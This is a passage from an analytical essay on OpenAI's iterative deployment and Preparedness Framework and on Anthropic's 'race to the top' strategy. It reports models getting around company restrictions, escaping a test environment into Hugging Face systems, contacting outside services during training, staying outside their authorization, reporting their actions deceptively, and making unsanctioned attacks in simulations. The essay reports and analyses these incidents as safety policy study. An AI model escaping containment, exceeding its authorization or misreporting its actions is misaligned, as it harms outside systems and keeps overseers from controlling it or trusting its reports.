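A small calculation shows how much depends on whether learning keeps up. Suppose the first release has a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm, and the chance at each later release is the previous one multiplied by a fixed factor *r*. When learning outpaces capability, *r* is below 1, and when capability outpaces learning, it is above 1. The chances for ten releases add up to

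0.1% × (1 − *r*¹⁰) / (1 − *r*),

or simply to 1% when *r* is exactly 1.

| Factor *r* | Chance at the tenth release | Total over ten releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | about 0.008% | about 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | about 3.8% | about 11% |

Adding the chances slightly overstates the overall risk here, because irreversible harm needs to happen only once. With a factor of 0.75, the total never passes 0.4%, however many models the company releases. With a factor of 1.5, the overall risk passes 50% at the fifteenth release.

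The first release is equally risky in every row, and the early record would probably look the same. The probability of ten releases without irreversible harm is 99.6% if the factor is 0.75 and 89% if it is 1.5. Someone who considered those two factors equally likely, and then saw ten such releases, should be only about 53% confident in the lower one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the strategy is working. Recoverable failures are more informative, because they are more common and a company can check whether they are becoming rarer, smaller or quicker to catch.

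The calculation leaves out the risk that would remain if OpenAI held a model back and a less careful company released a similar one. It also treats every release as public, which turned out to matter in 2026.

### The pause that OpenAI reported in July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, described a general-purpose model that the company had built to work alone for very long periods. Some staff had limited, monitored access. The model often kept trying where earlier ones would have given up, and it sometimes found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. The company's existing tests had not revealed this behavior.

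OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks and gave users more ways to see what it was doing. It also built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. It then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing this account, in which it wrote that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

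"Deployment" here meant a trial among the company's own staff, a narrower sense than in the 2025 document. OpenAI had argued that deployment gives society time to adapt, but an internal trial gives society very little time to do so. One of the failures did reach the outside world, when the model published some of its work where it should not have. OpenAI quickly withdrew the work, but this did not undo the publication, because other people had already seen it and built on it. The publication did no harm, and the work was apparently good.

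It is hard to say what would have counted against iterative deployment on OpenAI's reading. If the tests had caught the failures, that would have been a success for testing, which is part of the method. If the model had behaved well, the trial would have gone smoothly. The failures came to light during use, and OpenAI took that as support too. If the term is read this loosely, only a disaster could discredit it, and learning then that the approach was flawed would be of limited use.

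Some less drastic outcomes should still have worried OpenAI. Outsiders might have discovered the failures months later, or the company might have been unable to cut off access. The same sort of failure might have returned in a later model, or the remedies might have made no difference when OpenAI replayed the tasks. OpenAI checked for the last of these, and its remedies passed. So the trial could have produced evidence against the method, although OpenAI did not say beforehand what a bad result would be.

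OpenAI's reading has a good defence. The company claimed that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behavior in advance, so a company also needs limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause. All of that held up in this trial, and OpenAI didn't claim that failures are welcome or that wider release is always safer. If it had trusted its tests and gone straight to a public release, it would have met the same failures with far more people using the model. On this view, the failures are no argument against the trial, because a trial is meant to find them before a wider release.

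This supports limited, monitored access much better than it supports the slogan that deployment aids safety. The trial helped because OpenAI kept it small, watched it and could stop it. GPT-2's staged release had the same virtues, and OpenAI had cited that release as an example of too much caution. A critic could also ask why the better monitor wasn't in place before the trial. OpenAI's answer is that test conditions never perfectly match real use. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much use to allow before the monitoring is good enough.

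### A failure before any release

By the time OpenAI published that account, a more serious failure had happened. Earlier in July, its models had broken out of an internal test and into systems at Hugging Face. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI began treating the breach as a security incident on July 5. Its July 20 post does not mention the breach, and OpenAI may not yet have known how far it went. In August, OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

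Learning from release cannot prevent harm that comes before release. In this case OpenAI was only testing the model when another company's systems were compromised. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* notes that Anthropic and Meta had separately reported similar escapes during internal testing. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks were now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself". If so, the calculation above should count the models that a company trains and tests as well as those it releases.

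OpenAI similarly acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. It had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It now required stronger isolation and broader monitoring, which took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models were using.

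OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for its attempts. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold. Iterative deployment depends on learning lessons in time to act on them, and OpenAI made that time by stopping work. It deserves credit for doing so at considerable expense, but the pause also shows that even a company that has made learning from experience a principle cannot assume it will have enough time.

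A smaller breach on September 20 partly tested the remedies. A model in training found a limited way to contact an outside service. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added further barriers. The same broad kind of failure had recurred within three months, which is evidence that OpenAI had not learned the lesson, though it caught this breach quickly and the damage was much smaller. By November OpenAI had a system that could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

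### Safety cases and the order of proof

On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that structured documentation of a model's safety "should be required" before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of argument Anthropic had drawn on for its policy in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training.

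This reverses the burden of proof that Brundage had complained about, in which someone who is worried must show that a model is dangerous. A safety case requires whoever wants to continue to argue that continuing is safe, so a lack of evidence becomes a reason to stop. OpenAI did stop in one case around the same time, when it abandoned a planned release, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

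OpenAI's language about caution had changed too. Writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*. A later policy statement from OpenAI quotes his plea for "extreme caution" and refers to deciding when AI development "should slow or stop". This does not strictly contradict the remark about GPT-2, since extreme caution about a powerful system need not be outsized. But by September 2026 OpenAI was presenting caution as part of its method, after contrasting the two in 2025.

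In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors them throughout. Next, employees use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in the level of danger. Public release comes last, after more tests, including tests by outsiders for the most capable models. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. 日本時事新聞 adds that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

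For released models, all this extends iterative deployment. OpenAI still widens access in steps and relies on investigating misuse afterwards and learning from it. Monitored use can also supply some of the evidence a safety case needs. For training, however, the September proposal replaces the premise that a company can proceed and correct its mistakes later. OpenAI's explanation of why AI safety cases are hard also weakens the premise of continuity. It cites "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", which is a reason to doubt that the next model will resemble the current one closely enough for the same lessons to apply.

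The replacement is incomplete. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and "should be required" doesn't specify who would impose the requirement. Asking for protection before release wasn't entirely new either. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had called for safeguards during development at its highest capability level, but the September proposal would cover any frontier reinforcement learning run.

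Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to write a compelling safety case for a model capable of serious harm. He expects companies and auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to continue, so dangerous work will go ahead with formal approval. If he is right, OpenAI will have shifted the burden of proof without making it much harder to meet. Westover would rather restrict AI development now, but he shares one of OpenAI's original concerns, that rules which only block dangerous deployments will discourage companies from releasing models at all and leave the public with a false sense of security about what AI can do.

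## "Preparedness": a name borrowed from emergency planning

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to train or release. "Preparedness" is a term from emergency planning, where it usually names one of four phases of work. Mitigation, which some planners call prevention, makes a disaster less likely or less harmful, for example by keeping houses off a flood plain. Preparedness means getting ready in case the disaster happens anyway, by storing supplies, planning evacuation routes and running drills. Response is the rescue work, and recovery is the rebuilding.

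A town that prepares for floods can't do anything about the rain. OpenAI builds the models it is preparing for, so it is more like a chemical plant. The plant needs sirens and an evacuation plan, but it can also store less of the poisonous chemical or stop making it. If its managers called all their safety work "preparedness", the name would leave out some of their best options.

The word doesn't rule those options out. "We aren't prepared for the flood" assumes that a flood is coming, but "We aren't prepared for a flood" doesn't, and neither does "preparedness" on its own. The word does suggest that the danger comes from somewhere else and that the company's job is to be ready. But the framework also requires OpenAI to stop developing a model under some conditions, which an emergency planner would call prevention.

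### From a team to a framework

OpenAI announced a Preparedness team in October 2023. That month, OpenAI (2023) also described a framework it was developing, in an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit. It published the first version on December 18, calling it a "living document" for tracking, evaluating, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks. The team would test the limits of what models could do and write reports for decision-makers. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version, welcomed its separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further.

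Some people who followed these policies preferred OpenAI's "preparedness" to "responsible scaling" because it would lead outsiders to ask what the company was preparing for, and so suggest that there might be something to fear. Others thought the older term was too well established to replace. The new name also implies less about the company's conduct. A company can work on preparedness while admitting that it is unprepared, but one that calls its scaling responsible has already judged itself favorably. But like "responsible scaling", the name would still fit if the company removed every promise to stop.

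In the second version, dated April 15, 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. It split "model autonomy" into separate abilities, of which it tracked only self-improvement. It also gave safety drills a lower priority in favor of having testers continuously attack its safeguards.

An emergency planner would find the decision about drills odd, because drills show whether people will do what the plan says. OpenAI may have needed them later. Under rules OpenAI described in August 2026, staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alert. In the September breach, the work continued for far more than 30 minutes after a person began checking. OpenAI may not have classed that alert as top priority, but drills are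 a good way to discover this kind of delay.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated back to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). None of the nine safety announcements OpenAI listed between October 7 and November 9 was a revised framework.

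### Which harms qualify

The 2025 framework covers only "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To track a capability, OpenAI must also be able to measure it and describe how it could lead to such harm. The harm must be new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

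These criteria suit dangers that resemble disasters, such as an epidemic or an attack on a power grid. They fit less well with harms that build up slowly across many small cases. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet them and that many of the problems persuasion raises needed society-wide solutions. It still prohibited using its products for political manipulation under other policies. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put the removal of mass manipulation from the framework in its headline.

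In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He pointed out that the framework's first version had defined the Critical level for persuasion as a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. That would surely be a severe danger, and it's hard to see why it would be easy to remedy. OpenAI has a better case for leaving out the weaker persuasive abilities that models already had.

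### How the thresholds work

OpenAI tracks three categories of capability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without a person |
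| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

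OpenAI first runs automated tests and can add slower studies by experts if the results are unclear. It tries to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find ways to get more out of it.

A model at the High level in any category needs strong security against theft. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against misuse before releasing the model to the public. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs protections against its own misbehavior before large numbers of employees use it, because a model that can break out of a test environment could otherwise defeat the monitoring that OpenAI relies on for every other risk.

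At the Critical level in all three categories, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt is therefore always temporary in principle, and OpenAI writes the standard that ends it. The framework has no level at which the company would permanently give up on building a model.

The general test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't quantify "sufficiently." *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, approved of the kinds of misuse protection OpenAI proposed but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

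Much therefore depends on who decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints staff to a Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and the group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which gives them something specific to object to. Still, unlike most mayors deciding whether to order an evacuation, OpenAI's leaders have a financial interest in the decision, because they have a product to sell.

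### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The current text lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's.

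The emergency planning analogy fits this situation quite well because the hazard comes from outside the company. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm and may keep useful tools from defenders.

Being "more protective than the other AI developer" is a low bar when the other developer has almost no protections. Several companies could also reason this way in turn, each adding a little risk to a baseline the others had raised. OpenAI says it included the condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The requirement to announce any change is probably the most useful part, since it would at least give outsiders a chance to dispute OpenAI's reasoning. Anthropic had similar exceptions for its rivals' conduct, but OpenAI put this one in the body of its framework, with conditions attached.

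### Astra reaches the Critical level

The critique of the 2025 version said the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high, but a model reached that threshold less than seventeen months after OpenAI published it.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of tasks were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would go more slowly until the right safeguards were in place.

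OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, confirmed that Astra met the threshold, a conclusion OpenAI had not reached about any earlier model. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it found new flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a person's computer when they opened a web page.

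In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI relied on other safeguards, such as monitoring, to deal with the requests Astra didn't refuse. In another test, the company gave models extremely hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, which Axios also reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Gangwar noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that the model came out that month as GPT-6 Astra.

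It is debatable whether OpenAI halted development as its framework required. It stopped parts of the work, but on August 28, four days before declaring Astra Critical, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. In OpenAI's defense, the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and by September its blog posts had described the ones it was using. But the framework's own appendix gives example safeguards only for the High level. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and the rewrite was still unfinished when Astra reached that level. OpenAI was therefore not fully prepared in the emergency planner's sense of having the plan ready beforehand.

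Even so, the framework seems to have affected what the company did. It gave staff a threshold written long before Astra existed, and the possibility that the model had crossed it was enough to trigger delays and extra testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities were getting ahead of safety. The breach at Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier, though, so it's hard to say how much of the caution came from the framework.

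### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorization and one of how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

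Both results concern how the model behaved, whereas the High and Critical thresholds are based on what a model can do. The results are still relevant to the framework, because OpenAI can argue that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe by showing that it follows instructions and rarely deceives people. So the decision fits the framework, but OpenAI could have made it even if the model had crossed no new threshold.

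This is the clearest case of "preparedness" coinciding with a decision to hold back. OpenAI gave up the launch of a finished product that already had a launch date, but it kept the underlying model, which it said it would use for later versions.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and he thought competitors might take advantage of the delay. He wanted governments to assess models before release. He also reported that the AI Security Institute had found that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, made unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. The tests differed, and the model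 often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so both findings may be accurate. But they cast some doubt on OpenAI's judgment that its safeguards were sufficient, which the framework left to the company to make.

### Counting OpenAI's words

The framework is one of hundreds of documents OpenAI has published. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied how the company's public language changed between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 454 documents: 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications. After cleaning the text by computer, they grouped related words into 75 concepts, counting "safe", "safety" and "safely" as one, and totaled each concept by year. They also read the documents that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

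In the web articles from 2024, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" 7 times. Only 16 of the 424 articles used any form of "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most was about a new compliance chief whose previous job title included the word.

These are raw totals, so some of the growth may come from OpenAI publishing more. Comparisons within a single year don't have this problem, and a ratio of about 98 to 1 is too large to be an accident of counting. OpenAI clearly preferred to discuss its responsibilities in terms of safety and risk.

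The counts are weaker evidence of which harms OpenAI named. "Ethics" isn't a harm, and an article about racial bias or job losses might never use the word. "Safety" can refer to a bioweapon, a teenager's wellbeing or a training exercise for robots. In the study, for example, "policy" appeared 143 times in the web articles of 2017, mainly because in reinforcement learning a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The framework's five criteria are better evidence of which harms count, because they show what OpenAI left out and why.

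Wilfley and colleagues go further and conclude that this language shapes priorities inside the company and favors staff who work on technical safety and compliance. That may be true, but they studied what OpenAI chose to publish and did not interview or survey any employees. A researcher there may worry a great deal about fairness and write "safety" because that is her team's name, and another may use the word every day without believing that the models are dangerous.

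## "Race to the top": a name that assumes taking part

"Race to the top" reverses "race to the bottom", an older phrase about governments. Companies in the United States can choose which state to incorporate in, and states earn taxes and fees from those that do. In 1933 Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that states had competed for this business in a race "not of diligence but of laxity". Lawyers and economists came to call such competition a race to the bottom. Each government loosens its rules to attract companies, and all of them end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

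Competition can also push standards up. The political scientist David Vogel called one version the California effect. Carmakers had to meet California's strict exhaust rules to sell cars there, and other governments later tightened their own. In 2009 the Obama administration used the name Race to the Top for a contest among states for $4.35 billion in school funding. In both cases a government outside the competition set the standard and could reward those who met it.

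In AI, the competitors are usually companies. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores, a New York state legislator, describes companies under pressure to skip safety steps because rivals that skip them reach the market first. He wants a law that sets minimum standards for every company. Anthropic thinks a company can do part of this by setting an example.

### How Anthropic's meaning changed

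Anthropic was using "race to the top" by September 2023, when it announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required it to pause training if its protections fell behind its models. Anthropic argued that this gave it a reason to solve safety problems, because it would have to solve them to keep scaling. It hoped that if all frontier companies adopted similar rules, they would put their competitive energy into safety work. The reward in this version of the race was permission to keep scaling, which only matters to a company that has committed to pausing otherwise. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, repeated the argument almost word for word.

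Later versions of the idea relied less on stopping. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, posted in November 2023, called for a race to the top in which companies and countries "build off each others' ideas". In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei argued that the way the company competes in the market could start such a race. Anthropic lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among its values in *Making AI systems you can rely on* and repeats it to job applicants in *Shape how AI meets the world*.

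Amodei gave his fullest definition of the "Race to the Top" in November 2026. He uses the term to mean proving through Anthropic's own conduct that a company can act responsibly, then relying on "market-like forces" to spread that conduct through the industry. He rejects the idea that Anthropic is hurrying to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one.

That reading of the phrase is understandable. In the same essay, Amodei argues against pausing partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, splits Anthropic's founding thesis into two claims. The first is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful companies have to stay at the frontier. The second is that competition on safety will lead rivals to raise their standards. Amodei's definition covers only the second claim, so an employee could accept the definition while doubting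 the first.

The 2023 meaning of "race to the top" no longer applied after February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and so removed the incentive that was supposed to drive the race. The phrase still made sense because Anthropic had attached it to a different incentive, the wish to attract staff and customers.

### How copying is supposed to work

In Amodei's account, a company adopts a responsible practice that attracts job candidates, and its rivals adopt the same practice to stop losing people. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who pursue their own interests can produce good results that nobody planned. He thinks people underestimate the effect because it works through many separate decisions.

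Anthropic uses hiring to add to the market pressure on other companies. When a candidate accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. He reports that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

This makes employees part of the strategy before they start work. A new hire who passes on the message is helping Anthropic influence its rivals, and if X was her reason, she is also being honest. She doesn't have to agree with Amodei about anything else. She might think Anthropic is building dangerous models too fast and still want its competitors to publish better risk reports.

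Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit may cite X whether or not they care about it. The rejected companies would then overestimate how much X matters to recruits. Amodei's evidence has other gaps. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can become much more interested in a practice without ever adopting it.

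His essay also describes two routes that don't require a race. If Anthropic publishes a safety technique that works, rivals can adopt it for that reason alone, and published risk analyses can help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

### Which practices rivals would copy

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a rival expects to lose talent and customers worth 3 units if it ignores a practice that Anthropic has adopted. It gains from copying the practice only if doing so costs less than 3 units.

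| What the rival could do | Loss avoided | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish thorough risk reports | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Publish thinner reports that look much the same | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Delay training for a long time | 3 | 10 | −7 |

The rival copies the risk reports but not the delay, so the mechanism favours practices that take little time or money. It can also favour imitations, because the rival does better with thin reports if recruits and customers can't easily tell them from thorough ones.

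Anthropic could try to strengthen its pull, but the loss that rivals feared would have to more than triple to make the long delay worth copying. The obvious way to take more of their staff and customers is to get further ahead of them.

Much of the cost of a delay is business lost to companies that keep training. If all the companies delayed together, the cost to each might fall from 10 to 2, which they might well accept for the sake of safety. But a company that copies the delay while several rivals keep training still loses nearly 10. Companies would therefore never reach a joint delay by copying it one at a time, which is one reason Amodei and others now want agreements or laws on pacing.

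Customers do not always push companies toward safer practices either. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and that Amodei says rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company. A rival deciding whether to adopt such a practice has to weigh the recruits it would keep against the customers it would annoy.

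In a dispute in early 2026, both things happened at once. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so the public seems to have rewarded the refusal. But within hours of the department's decision, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought its agreement allowed a broad range of military uses. At least in the short run, a large contract was worth more to OpenAI than matching Anthropic's popular stand.

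### What the phrase takes for granted

Anthropic first wrote that it hoped to "create" a race to the top, and its list of values still refers to igniting one. Neither wording presupposes that a race exists. Someone who says "We haven't ignited a race to the top" leaves open whether there is a race of any kind. By 2026 Amodei was writing "the Race to the Top", a phrase that normally presupposes a race. The capital letters complicate this because they make the phrase a name for a strategy, and people can use such a name without taking it literally, as when they discuss the War on Drugs without believing that there is a war.

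The phrase also suggests that whoever uses it is a competitor, because only competitors can race. A regulator would be outside the race, and so would a company that declined to build frontier models, even if it did more for safety than anyone in it. California raised standards for cars without making any, but a company that hopes to win recruits away from frontier AI companies more or less has to be a frontier AI company itself. The assumption that Anthropic should take part comes more from its strategy than from the wording, but the phrase makes that assumption easy to overlook.

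Amodei concedes that taking part has a drawback. The strategy works better for the leading company, he writes, because it can pull others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

The footnote is milder than Anthropic's comment earlier that autumn that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, included that comment in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this one better. If safety is impossible from second place, almost any compromise that keeps Anthropic ahead can pass for a safety measure, whereas a strategy that works from second place would sometimes let Anthropic give up its lead.

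Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how the first view can take hold. He joined Anthropic in 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before he wrote the letter. In his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually saw pushing forward as desirable. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind. He blames the belief that Anthropic would do more good than its competitors, which he says made compromises on safety easier to justify. A person could hold that belief without using the phrase "race to the top", so his letter is better evidence about the strategy than about the phrase's effect on employees.

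Amodei can point to cases where Anthropic gave up a competitive advantage. It had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. He thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It was one of nine costly decisions he listed in reply to Calvin. Mowshowitz accepts that all nine were costly, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

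### Whether rivals followed

Other companies did publish frameworks like Anthropic's. OpenAI's came three months later and Google DeepMind's in May 2024. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, notes in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025) that Meta took 17 months, and says this was not very fast for a race.

The order of publication does not establish that Anthropic's policy caused the others. Dubach suggests that the companies may have developed similar frameworks in parallel because they faced similar pressure from regulators. Early documents partly support this. In September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its current safety standards overlapped significantly with commitments it had recently made to the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI then described their plans in documents for the British government. ARC Evals may be another common cause, since it was advising several parties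 on such policies and Anthropic credited it with originating the approach that inspired its own. Anthropic's example probably mattered, if only because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a finished policy to look at, but nobody can say how much.

Dubach proposes comparing how fast companies adopt each other's safety practices with how fast capabilities spread. As of May 2026, he thought capabilities were spreading faster. The comparison is a sensible test of whether safety is keeping up, but it does not show who influenced whom. Better evidence of influence would be an expensive practice that no government had asked for and that rivals copied after Anthropic adopted it first.

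The closest example of a race to the top may be companies holding back models that are good at hacking. Anthropic began holding back Mythos in February, and in September OpenAI planned to restrict Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's restriction was costly and came after Anthropic's. However, OpenAI's own framework already required safeguards for such a model, and its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems two months earlier, so OpenAI had enough reasons to be careful without Anthropic's example.

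Other companies can also influence Anthropic. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledged, in a footnote to Amodei's November essay, that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer. OpenAI published its own safety principles for the industry within hours of that essay. A believer in a race to the top could count both as successes, since the theory does not require Anthropic to be first every time. A sceptic could say that the two companies arrived at similar ideas because they were under the same pressures. Some of the commenters InfoQ quotes took the more cynical view that both companies wanted protection from their competitors.

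Companies can copy weaker practices too. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first to supplement its main policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules for models used inside the company. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI later published its own separate governance framework, but did so to explain how its practices fit new laws, so shared regulatory pressure is again a good explanation for the similarity.

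### What Anthropic's own reasoning implies

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that the least careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone. This implies that the "race to the top" has limits, since Anthropic would have had much less reason to give up the promise if it had expected a pause to raise its rivals' standards. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

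As in the table, Anthropic expects rivals to copy a practice that costs 2 but not one that costs 10. Some of its most expensive former promises are now only recommendations for the whole industry. Two promises to delay remain, and in one of them Anthropic commits to catch up with its rivals' protections rather than surpass them.

This is consistent with Amodei's view that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that the Race to the Top is a way to counteract it. But it also means the phrase describes only the part of his strategy that deals with affordable precautions. If the worst dangers require expensive precautions, Anthropic needs another way to address them.

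On November 30, 2026, the company announced an expensive delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Whether rivals match it will be better evidence about the mechanism than the frameworks of 2023.

### Raising the floor

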